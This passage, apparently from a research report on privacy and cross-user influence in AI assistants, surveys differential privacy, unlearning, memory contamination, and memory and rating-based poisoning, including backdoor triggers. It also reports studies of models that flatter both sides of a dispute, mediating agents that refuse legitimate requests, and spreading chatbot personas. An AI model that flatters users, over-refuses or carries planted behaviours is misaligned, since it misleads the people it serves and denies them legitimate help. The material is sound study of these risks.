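With ε = 2, e<sup>ε</sup> is 7.39, so odds of 1 to 99 can rise to 7.39 to 99, a probability of 7.39 / 106.39, or about 7%. With ε = 8, e<sup>ε</sup> is 2,981, and the probability can rise to about 97%.

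| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These limits are for the worst case, in which the attacker may know everything about the training except whether it included Ana's data. Known attacks usually achieve much less, so training with ε = 8 can still reduce leaks considerably, even though the guarantee at that value is very weak.

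It also matters what the limit protects. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, protects single prompts rather than people. If a company promises ε = 0.5 for each message and Ana has written 20, the limits multiply, and the guarantee for everything she wrote is only

20 × 0.5 = 10

If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the company trained on a particular message of Ana's, that estimate could rise to only 1.6%, but a 1% estimate that the company trained on any of her messages could rise to 99.6%. Customers can therefore learn very little from a small advertised ε unless the company says whether it applies to messages or users.

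The usual way to provide the guarantee is to change how training calculates each step. For a user-level version, the program combines all of Ana's messages into one proposed change to the weights. If the change is larger than a fixed limit, C, the program shrinks it to C. It then adds up the changes from all N users in the batch, adds random noise and divides by N:

update = (sum of limited changes + noise) / N

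Suppose the limit is 1 and Ana's 20 messages would produce a change of size 6. The program shrinks the change to 1, so in a batch of 10,000 users she can move the average by at most 0.0001. The noise makes it hard to tell whether she moved it at all. The model can still learn what many users' messages have in common, because their changes add up while the noise stays the same size. This is why *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) stresses that private training needs very large batches.

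Researchers like differential privacy for two reasons, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). First, nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee unless they use the original data again. A prompt therefore can't get around the guarantee the way one got around ChatGPT's chat training. Second, a developer who uses the same data repeatedly can calculate how the privacy losses add up.

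The second property is awkward for continual learning. A company that updates its model every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year. If Ana uses the product throughout and each update has ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 17.5 for the year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows for as long as the company learns from her.

### Private training in practice

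Google has for years used user-level guarantees for the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each phone calculates a change to the model from what its owner types and sends Google only that change. The training method limits how much each phone can influence the model. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ of one in ten billion. Leaving aside δ, a 1% suspicion that a particular person's data was used in training could rise to 2.7% under the strongest of these guarantees and to 99.99% under the weakest.

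Differential privacy reduced quality so little that Google required it for all later Gboard models of this kind. But suggesting the next word is an easy task for which a few million weights are enough. Google could also train the models on public text first and then draw on millions of phones.

Large language models lose more quality when they are trained privately. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2. The standard test found no memorised text, but Google judged the model about as good as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee protects each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each user, so it would be much weaker for someone who had contributed many passages.

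Privately fine-tuning an existing model is easier than privately training a new one, but *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that it still often makes the results substantially worse. Better methods can recover part of the loss. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adjusting the noise and the limit on each example's influence during training reduced average perplexity from 2.14 to 1.49 at ε = 0.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from, so lower is better. The improvement was about twice as large as at ε = 8, where less noise is added.

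Protecting privacy with noise is hardest for small organisations, because the same noise is 200 times as large relative to the average update when a batch has 50 employees instead of 10,000 users. A company that wants its own model to learn from its staff would have to accept either a weak privacy guarantee or a model that learns very little. Models trained on so few people are also the most likely to memorise what one person said.

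### What the guarantee does not cover

User-level differential privacy protects gossip less well than a secret that someone has told only to a chatbot, because it limits leakage from each user's data separately. If Ana's interview comes up in her own chats and in those of three friends, the model can learn about it from four people. With ε = 2 for each user, the combined limit is 8. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the secret was in the data could then become about 97% sure, compared with 7% if only Ana had mentioned it.

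People who don't use the product have no limit of their own. If only Ana mentions her son's asthma, he is as well protected as she is, but he is less well protected if her husband and the boy's grandmother mention it too. Luda's training data had a similar gap, because each conversation on Science of Love included a partner who usually hadn't agreed to anything. Developers could group data by the person it describes instead of the person who typed it, but software would then have to recognise that "my son", "Ana's boy" and a first name all refer to the same child.

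The guarantee also permits inferences about a user from patterns in other people's data. If a model learns from millions of people that those who ask about notice periods are often changing jobs, it can infer that Ana, who asked about them, may be changing jobs too. It would have learned the pattern without her data, so the inference doesn't violate her privacy by this definition. Ana may still consider it a violation if her manager gets this information from the model.

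Differential privacy limits what the trained model reveals, but the company still has the original chats. Its employees or agents can read them, and thieves can steal them.

### Adapters for single users

A per-user adapter avoids much of this problem, because Ana's data are never used to train the weights that serve other people. The company doesn't need to add noise, and the adapter can learn her phone number without putting it in anyone else's replies.

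Storing a separate adapter for each user is manageable. If training corrects 64 of the model's grids and each correction takes 65,536 numbers, as in the earlier example, an adapter has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up roughly 8 megabytes. Adapters for 500 million users would take up about 4 petabytes. A service can also use the shared weights to process many users' messages together and apply each user's adapter separately.

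Du and colleagues report that low-rank adaptation, the method behind most adapters, reveals less about its training data than fine-tuning all the weights does, though stronger attacks may overcome this. For Ana, it matters more who can use her adapter. It is trained repeatedly on a small amount of text from one person, which is when memorisation is most likely. Anyone who obtains the adapter can try to extract what it holds, and so can anyone whose messages the service processes with it by mistake. A fault like the one that showed ChatGPT users other people's chat titles in 2023 could cause the service to load the wrong adapter. If the company averages adapters into the shared weights to improve the model for everybody, it also needs differential privacy.

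The main disadvantage of per-user adapters is that they don't learn from other users. If Ana teaches her adapter that a tax form has changed, the next user still has to teach theirs.

### Removing someone's data afterwards

The company can easily delete Ana's adapter, but removing her chats from shared weights is much harder, because training spreads what the model learns from each chat across many weights that also store other information. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but it doesn't specify how to remove that data from a model's weights.

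The only certain way to remove Ana's data from a model is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper version, in which a developer divides the users into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' answers. With 20 groups, removing Ana's data requires retraining only one model. However, each model learns less because it has a twentieth of the data, and running 20 large language models for every reply would be very expensive.

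Most research therefore looks for shortcuts. One is to reverse the usual training step for the text that the model should forget:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss

This makes the model less likely to produce Ana's sentences. If the developer takes too many such steps, the model also gets worse at everything related to those sentences, so developers usually combine the steps with ordinary training on other text.

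A model can seem to have forgotten text that it still stores. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested models that had been trained to forget certain text and still worked well otherwise. On average the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored each weight with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the share rose to 83%. The changes that had hidden the text were so small that rounding the weights removed most of them.

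To test whether a model has forgotten Ana's phone number, somebody has to keep the number. A test for her exact words would also miss a paraphrase, and it would not help with copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

A company can remove deleted chats from its data before it trains the next version, then withdraw the old version. This works if the new version starts from weights that were never trained on Ana's chats. If the company instead continues training the same weights, as frequent updates encourage, the new version carries over whatever those weights retain from her chats. After the Luda scandal, ScatterLab announced that it would destroy both the database and the model it had trained on the messages. That is a realistic remedy for a small chatbot, but a company would be very reluctant to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use because one of them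 asked.

### Learning from everyone with one model

A company may want to learn from all its users, serve them all the same model and keep their data private. It can easily do any two of these, but doing all three is harder. If it never trains on users' data, it can serve everyone the same model without leaking their chats through training. If it trains a separate adapter for each user, it keeps their data private, but users don't benefit from what the model learns from others. If it trains shared weights on everyone's conversations without privacy protections, the model may memorise private information and reveal it to other users.

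The most useful lessons are usually not secret, which makes the conflict between privacy and learning from users less severe. If thousands of people correct a chatbot about the same changed tax form, the model can learn the change even if no single person can influence it much. A sensible design would put such lessons in the shared weights, with a user-level privacy guarantee, and keep personal facts in each user's own memory or adapter.

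A strong privacy guarantee limits how much a model can learn from valuable but rare information. If only three users have an unusual disease, the model can't learn much from them, whether they mention a treatment that worked or their home addresses. People with the least common needs would then benefit least from what others have taught the model. A developer could ask such users for permission to learn from a specific conversation, and have a person check it first. This would be slow, but it would let the patients decide whether helping others with the disease is worth the risk.

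## How one person's input changes the answers others get

Learning from other users can make an assistant's answers worse even when nothing private is involved. Suppose Ana asks her team's shared assistant for last month's sales and tells it to leave out returned goods, as her report requires. If the assistant also leaves them out when a colleague asks for last month's sales, the colleague gets the wrong figure. The access checks that prevent leakage would not help, because the colleague may be allowed to read everything Ana wrote.

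In **cross-user contamination**, harmless input from one user wrongly changes the answers another user gets. **Poisoning** has the same effect but is deliberate. Preventing either requires a system to identify when a saved note applies, and preventing poisoning also requires it to assess whether the person who supplied the note can be trusted. Both can happen through the model's weights as well as through its memory. The ChatGPT update that made it flatter users may have been a case of contamination through the weights, caused by ratings users gave in good faith.

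### When "last year" means the past 12 months

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary requests can contaminate a shared assistant. In its example, three people ask the same assistant about hospital records. The first asks how many patients there were last year. The assistant takes this to mean the last calendar year and correctly answers zero. The second asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, for which the right answer is two. The assistant stores this exchange. When the third person repeats the first question word for word, the assistant wrongly answers two, without mentioning that it used the second person's definition.

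The researchers distinguish three types of contamination, according to what the assistant carries over.

| Type | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | One user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, so they appear in the next user's list of common lab tests |
| Transformation | A way of processing results | One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for a patient's hospital visits, so the next gets "nonzero" instead of 1 |
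| Procedural | A way of working | One user has the assistant skip messages that contain links when it counts messages, so the next user's ranking of colleagues is wrong |

They tested two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It stores each question with the code that answered it, then reuses that code for similar questions. They tested it on two databases of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other assistant works in a simulated Slack workspace and reads everyone's earlier conversations with it.

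In each test, the assistant did one user's task with and without another user's earlier exchange in its memory. The tests included only tasks that it completed correctly without the exchange. With the exchange, the result changed in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. Nearly all the failures on eICU were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, the assistant gave no answer in 41% of the failures, which a user would at least notice.

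These are not rates for ordinary use. The researchers wrote 34 special instructions by hand, choosing ones that would cause errors for other people, and paired them with closely related tasks. In the hospital tests, the memory held only five entries and the assistant retrieved four of them, so it was almost certain to see the other user's. In practice, several things have to go wrong:

chance of a wrong answer = P(memory holds a conflicting instruction) × P(assistant retrieves it, if it is there) × P(assistant misapplies it, if retrieved)

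The study measures roughly the last of these. If the first two were, hypothetically, 2% and 50%, a 60% chance of misapplying the instruction would produce six wrong answers per 1,000 questions. That is far less than 60%, but it could still be serious in a hospital if nobody noticed the errors.

Some of the answers marked wrong are also debatable. One user asked for the most frequent procedures and wanted each procedure counted once per patient, which is reasonable. In the study, using that method for the next user is scored as an error because the test's answer key counts every occurrence. Even if both methods are defensible, people who ask the same question should not get different answers because of who used the assistant in between.

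### Cleaning notes before the system stores them

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried having GPT-4o rewrite each exchange before the system saved it. The rewrite kept the basic task and the facts but removed personal definitions, formats and methods. If GPT-4o could not separate the two safely, the system saved nothing.

| Type of contamination | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83% → 0% | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
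| Transformation | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
| Procedural | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |
| Overall | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the memory there consisted of conversations, so removing an instruction from the text also removed its effect. The hospital assistant also stored code, which the cleaning often left unchanged. For example, one user wanted only the size of the change in a patient's respiration, so the assistant wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning removed the user's special request but kept the code, so a later user who wanted the change from the first reading to the last got 26 instead of −1.

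A method of counting can shape the whole query, so a program can't remove it by deleting a single line of code, as it might with a rounding rule. This is why procedural contamination fell least on both hospital databases. The assistant also copied old code more often on MIMIC-III, where many questions require it to combine three or more tables. Yang and colleagues suggest having the assistant write new code from a cleaned description, which should remove more of the contamination but gives up much of the benefit of storing solutions.

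The timing of the cleaning also matters. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions between agents that read a running summary of the conversation. They ran each discussion twice, once with a hostile first reply and once with a constructive one. After a hostile start, the summaries left out the insults but kept the sense of conflict, and every summary passed an automatic check for toxic language. Later agents' replies still had an average toxicity of 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 after a constructive start.

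Rewriting the finished summaries reduced this gap only from 0.140 to 0.086, while rewriting toxic messages before the system summarised them reduced it to 0.0006. The experiment tested hostile tone, not factual errors, and the gap was about a tenth as large with a Llama model instead of GPT-4o mini. Still, the result suggests that developers should clean the original conversation before summarising it, because a summary can preserve an influence that a filter no longer detects.

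A summary can also make a doubtful statement sound certain. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent had to handle the same subject in another. The agent's notes sometimes made the claim sound more certain than the user had, and the agent relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. If Ana writes that a supplier may be closing, her colleagues should not later hear that it is closing.

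Cleaning can also remove special instructions that are worth sharing, such as a finance department's official definition of a sale. Yang and colleagues did not measure this loss. The system could instead keep these instructions and record where they apply. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes that writing to shared memory should keep or narrow the scope of information and never silently widen it. Under this rule, the assistant could store Ana's instruction as applying to her monthly report, but not as a general definition of sales.

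Labelling each instruction with the person who gave it may not be enough to protect other users' answers. Hu and colleagues found that sharing users' preferences made a Gemma model worse at coding, even though the system labelled other people's preferences with their source and presented them only as hints. Labels worked much better in So and colleagues' study of shared passwords. This may be because a password clearly belongs to one person, whereas a colleague's way of naming variables could easily be the rule for the whole team.

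### From Tay to poisoned memory

Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early case of users corrupting a chatbot. Tay was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is an imperfect example of poisoning, because users got some of the worst posts by telling it to repeat their words, which required no learning.

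Modern memory systems are vulnerable to subtler attacks. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which an attacker who could only send ordinary queries planted records in a shared memory, and those records later affected another user's tasks. In another experiment, an attacker who could write to the memory directly succeeded at least 80% of the time by poisoning fewer than one in 1,000 records. Having many legitimate records offers little protection, because the software retrieves only the few that best match a question, and an attacker can write a record to match.

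Deleting the planted note may not undo the damage if the agent has already used it to write other notes. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, also described in the survey, an agent learned new skills from harmful ones. Removing the harmful skills restored little of its lost performance, while removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

A system that records which conversation each note came from can delete a conversation and its notes together, but it may also lose a lot of good information. In one test, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes when each note summarised a whole session, and 3.8% when each note covered only four messages. Bad input is therefore much easier to remove without losing good information when each note draws on a few clearly recorded messages.

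### Companies that plant memories

Poisoning can also come from people who never use the assistant. CJR reported hidden prompts in buttons that offer to summarise a web page. These work because a link to a chatbot can contain a ready-made prompt, which the chatbot receives when the user clicks.

Microsoft (2026) found the prompts by examining links in emails over 60 days. All came from real businesses rather than criminals, and one of the businesses sold security products. Some prompts tried to insert an entire sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Companies don't need much skill to do this because free tools generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

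These findings show that companies are trying to plant memories, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft did not measure how many users received different recommendations as a result. If such a prompt reached a team's shared memory, one person's click could affect the advice all their colleagues get.

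A planted preference may last longer than a planted falsehood. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests of 20 models with contaminated context. The models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their training, while preferences and instructions persisted in every case over ten turns. The test was short, but the difference makes sense. A model's training may contradict a false claim about a drug, but it gives the model no similar reason to reject an instruction to prefer one invoicing program.

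Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and delete anything they don't recognise. Copilot also filters known attack patterns and tries to separate a user's instructions from outside content. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent trusts only what its user has typed or explicitly confirmed. This rule can stop these buttons only if the software can distinguish a prompt that came in a link from one that the user typed. The rule would not prevent contamination by Ana's sales instruction, which she typed herself and was correct for her report.

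### Planting false facts through ratings

Poisoning the shared weights could affect every user of a chatbot. An ordinary user can't edit the training data but can choose what to ask and how to rate the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings are enough to plant false information. The attacker in their experiments could not write the model's replies, so the model had to produce the false statement before the attacker could reward it.

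The researchers got their main results with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and checked them on a similar model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained the model on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest represented ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the model questions that contained none of the attacker's special wording.

One aim of the attack was to make the model describe an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description in 5% of two-choice questions before training on the attacker's ratings, and in 51% or 65% afterward, depending on the version of the attack. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of knowledge across many subjects stayed at around 60%, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably not notice the attack.

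A model that guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so a rate of 51% means the attack reduced the model to guessing about the animal without teaching it the false answer. The other two rates are well above chance, so they are better evidence that the model had learned something false.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots usually do. With 2,000 ratings, its answers about both the animal and the news reverted to what it had learned before the attack. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but half of those ratings came from the attacker, and no real user would supply half of a company's feedback. The attack also worked less well with another training method, direct preference optimisation, after which the model gave the false answer to 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones.

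Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded programs that connected to a website without checking its identity, which can let a criminal intercept the data. After training with the same 10% share of planted ratings, 60% of the model's solutions to open programming tasks had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts its knowledge. Malicious ratings may therefore be more dangerous when they encourage bad habits the model already has than when they introduce false facts, such as an invented animal.

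### Whether honest users dilute a bad one

People often argue that one person's ratings would have little effect among everyone else's. If a company trains a model on 10 million ratings, 200 ratings from an attacker would make up only 0.002% of them.

This reply is convincing for subjects that many people ask about, since honest ratings of the same answers push the model the other way. It is less convincing for subjects that few ratings concern. Suppose only 50 of the 10 million ratings are about a small company that the attacker wants to discredit. The attacker's 200 ratings then make up 80% of all the feedback on that company. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 planted ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. They suspect that the ordinary ratings did so little to cancel the attack because most of them were about other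 subjects.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide evidence that the number of planted examples can matter more than their share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a secret phrase. The attack did not work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was only 0.00016% of the total.

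When researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a secret phrase, the number of planted examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Adding more clean data made little difference.

These attacks were easier than poisoning through ratings in two ways. The attacker wrote each planted document in full, and because the trigger was a secret phrase, no honest text taught the model to respond to it differently. Someone who wants to change the answer to an ordinary question has to overcome whatever the model already knows about it. In another experiment, a planted behaviour weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. A company that trains continually on feedback would give attackers more opportunities, but the continued training might also gradually undo what they had taught the model.

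Dilution probably protects popular subjects much better than obscure ones. Nobody has shown publicly whether a few hundred malicious ratings would have any effect among the many millions a large chatbot company could collect.

### What developers filter

How much one person's feedback changes the answers others get depends partly on how companies screen it, and little is public about that screening. OpenAI's Privacy Filter removes names and contact details before training, but it would leave in a false claim about a company's products. The sycophancy tests OpenAI has promised would also miss an isolated false fact or an insecure line of code. Hillel and colleagues told the major providers about the attack but could not test any safeguards in commercial systems.

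To judge the risk of poisoning, outsiders would need to know whether a company limits how many ratings it uses from one account, discards ratings of strange or repetitive requests, and checks that highly rated replies are true. It would also help to know how much weight the ratings have compared with other training signals, since a small weight would make poisoning harder. A reward model that strongly favoured accurate replies would also make it harder.

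The method behind user-level differential privacy could also help, because it limits how much one user can change the weights. An attacker's 200 ratings would then count as a single limited contribution. Someone with 200 accounts could get around the limit, so the company would also have to make it hard to open accounts in bulk. The limit would also apply to an honest expert who is the only person to correct the model on an obscure subject, since a rare correction looks much like a planted falsehood from the ratings alone.

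## Influence on relations among users

An assistant can change how its users treat each other without passing anything between them, unlike in leakage and contamination. For example, if Ana and a colleague each complain to the same assistant about the other and it sympathises with both, they may stop speaking to each other, even though it revealed no secrets and told neither of them anything false.

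This kind of influence takes four forms:

- **Taking each side's part.** The assistant supports whoever it is talking to, so two people in a dispute each become surer that the other is to blame.
- **Using one person's confidences to advise another.** Ana has told the assistant that she hates letting people down. When her manager asks how to find someone for weekend work, it suggests asking Ana in front of the team. The manager never learns why this works.
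- **Coordinating people who should act independently.** Three builders who are bidding for the same job ask one assistant what to charge, and its advice to each reflects what the others told it. The customer thinks she is comparing three independent bids.
- **Spreading a persona or belief.** A user posts text that a chatbot wrote in a particular character. Other people paste it into their own chats, and their chatbots take on the character too.

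No deployed model is publicly known to have deliberately set its users against each other. All four forms can occur without that aim, and they are easy to miss because each conversation may seem fine when reviewed on its own.

### Two colleagues ask for advice

Suppose Beth presented an analysis to the directors without mentioning that her colleague Ana had done most of it, and Ana then left Beth out of a meeting about the next analysis. Each privately asks the assistant what to do. Suppose also that each woman's approval of the answer is 0.9 if the assistant tells her she is right, 0.6 if it urges her to repair the relationship, and 0.1 if it tells her she is wrong (these numbers are invented).

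| Advice | Ana's approval | Beth's approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell each that she is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tell both that Ana is right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Urge both to repair the relationship | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model trained on approval learns to tell each of two quarreling coworkers that she is right, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. This happens even if nothing links their conversations, since training scores each one separately and flattery raises the score by 0.3 each time. The flattery harms their working relationship, which the ratings don't measure.

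A model that remembers both conversations has enough information to detect that it is encouraging both sides, but training still rewards it for doing so. Its flattery may even become more convincing. For example, if Beth has said that she fears for her job, the model can offer Ana a plausible story about why Beth took the credit.

Memory can also improve advice. If Beth has mentioned that a director cut Ana's name from the slides, the assistant could suggest that Ana ask what happened before assuming the worst. But even if this raised the approval score for urging repair from 0.6 to 0.8, flattery would still score higher.

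The colleagues might compare notes and discover that the assistant had agreed with both of them. Suppose this happens with probability q, and that each then gives it 0.2 instead of 0.9. Flattery still scores higher on average if

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q > 0.6

which is true as long as q is below about 43%. People who are quarrelling seldom show each other their chats, and most ratings come before they would have a chance to.

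The result changes if the two users ask in a thread that both can read, because the assistant can't then tell each of them that she alone is right. Taking one side gets an approval score of 0.5 and urging them to repair the relationship gets 0.6, so training on the same users' approval now favours urging repair, which is the better advice. However, a company can't move every dispute into a shared thread, because someone whose colleague is bullying her needs advice that the colleague won't read.

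### Flattering advice about real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested part of this scenario with real people. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 Reddit posts by people who the forum judged had behaved badly. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

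Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
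| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair was therefore 28%, 21% and 10% lower. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

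People still rated the flattering model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.9 and 0.6 in Ana and Beth's case, but training on millions of ratings can pick up small differences if they are consistent. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less but were no less influenced by it, so labeling replies as AI-written would probably not help.

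Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured what people intended to do just after one conversation, not what they did. It is good evidence that flattery makes one side less conciliatory, but it did not test a model advising both sides of the same quarrel.

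### Advice shaped by the other person's confidences

An access check can keep one user's private chats out of the assistant's context when another user asks for advice. It is less useful when the assistant is supposed to use information from both users, as when it mediates between them.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied agents that act for one person while talking to another, including an agent that mediates between two employees for a personnel department. It found that an agent can damage someone's position without disclosing a fact. In one example, an agent selling a car tells the buyer that the seller "seems pretty motivated". The agent hasn't revealed her lowest price, but the buyer now knows to bargain harder.

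In a test of 13 models in conversations where the other party applied pressure, nine failed in at most 19.5% of cases and three failed in at least 53.6%. Those three mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests from the person they worked for, such as a request to summarise her own notes. Adding seven rules to the instructions helped some models, but no method tested eliminated both leaks and refusals of this kind, since reducing leaks generally increased refusals. The main comparison used only 36 situations, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents.

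The advice to ask Ana in front of her team would pass a test for leaks, because it discloses nothing and the manager finds it helpful. A tester could detect the influence by asking for the same advice with and without Ana's private remarks in the assistant's memory and comparing the replies. Human mediators also hear both sides in private and use what they learn, but both parties know this and have agreed to it, while Ana thought she was only getting help with her own worries.

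### Competitors who share an adviser

A program that recommends rents to landlords has already led to a major court case about coordination, although it is not a language model. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that the program, sold by RealPage, let landlords compete less and charge more, because its recommendations drew on private data that competing landlords had shared.

Suppose two landlords each have empty flats listed at $2,000 a month. If neither knows the other's position, each may cut the rent to $1,900 for fear of losing tenants. A program with both landlords' data can detect that neither has cut the rent yet and advise both to wait. The landlords never have to speak to each other, and each may believe she is only following good advice.

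The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), a settlement with one of the landlords, lists the data, which included signed rents, discounts, visits and applications from possible tenants, vacancies and lease expiration dates. According to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025), the case was among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

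RealPage and the US Department of Justice announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to determine rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports that RealPage's models may not cover an area smaller than a state and that the company pays no penalty. RealPage also may not collect private data by phoning or emailing landlords, according to the Department of Justice. It must accept a court-appointed monitor for three years and help with the government's case against landlords.

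MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved RealPage's settlement. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, has also settled with the federal government. It agreed to pay nine states $7 million as well, though the court had not yet approved that agreement when Courthouse News reported it. The court had entered its final judgment on LivCor by 1 July 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). Because these companies settled, no trial in the federal case has tested whether the software caused them to charge higher rents.

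The terms would suit an assistant built on a language model, because they cover both the data the software reads when it recommends a price and the data its models learn from. The rule about states also makes sense, because a model of a whole state is much less likely than a model of one neighbourhood to reflect the plans of two or three landlords.

General chatbots pose less of this risk for now, because ChatGPT and Claude keep memory by account or by team. A specialised assistant would be much more like RealPage's program if it served most firms in one trade and trained on their private figures. Competitors could also end up with similar prices because they all ask the same model and get similar advice, which rules about private data would not prevent.

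### Personas that pass between users

An assistant can also affect people who have had no previous contact with each other, if its users start to promote it or its ideas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez investigated what chatbots were doing in cases of what people call AI-induced psychosis. Lopez searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, and found people posting on behalf of chatbots.

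The chatbots had taken on characters that often talked about spirals and a new era. According to *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, such personas spread between users and models through "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a text that people can paste into their own chatbot to bring out a similar character. A spore preserves a character so that somebody can revive it later. Stored memory could make a persona last longer, because a chatbot with saved notes about its name and mission can resume the character in the next chat without anyone pasting anything.

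Lopez thinks many of these users feel hopeful and important, and that the chatbots encouraged these feelings. The feelings would explain why the users recruit others without being paid or deceived about any particular fact. The people most affected tended to use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, have a mental illness or brain injury, or be interested in mysticism.

These cases show that people post such texts and pass them on. They can't show how common this is, because Lopez looked for striking accounts and did not count how many users had no such experience. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether cannabis or mysticism makes people more susceptible or is just common among people who post on such forums. A reader of a Reddit post also can't reliably distinguish a sincere believer from someone playing a game.

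The amount of harm is equally uncertain. In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the writer, apparently Lopez, says that many cases seemed borderline and that diagnosing strangers would be wrong, but that it would not be honest to write that most cases are harmless.

Calling the personas "parasitic" suggests that they act in order to spread. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which people share texts they find moving, as they did with chain letters, and the texts that work best in other people's chatbots become the most common. Researchers could test how much the texts contribute by giving seeds to some fresh copies of a model and ordinary mystical writing to others, then comparing how often the persona appears.

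### When members of a team disagree

A team's assistant will sometimes receive instructions that it can't all follow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe its task as choosing the action that gives the highest value of

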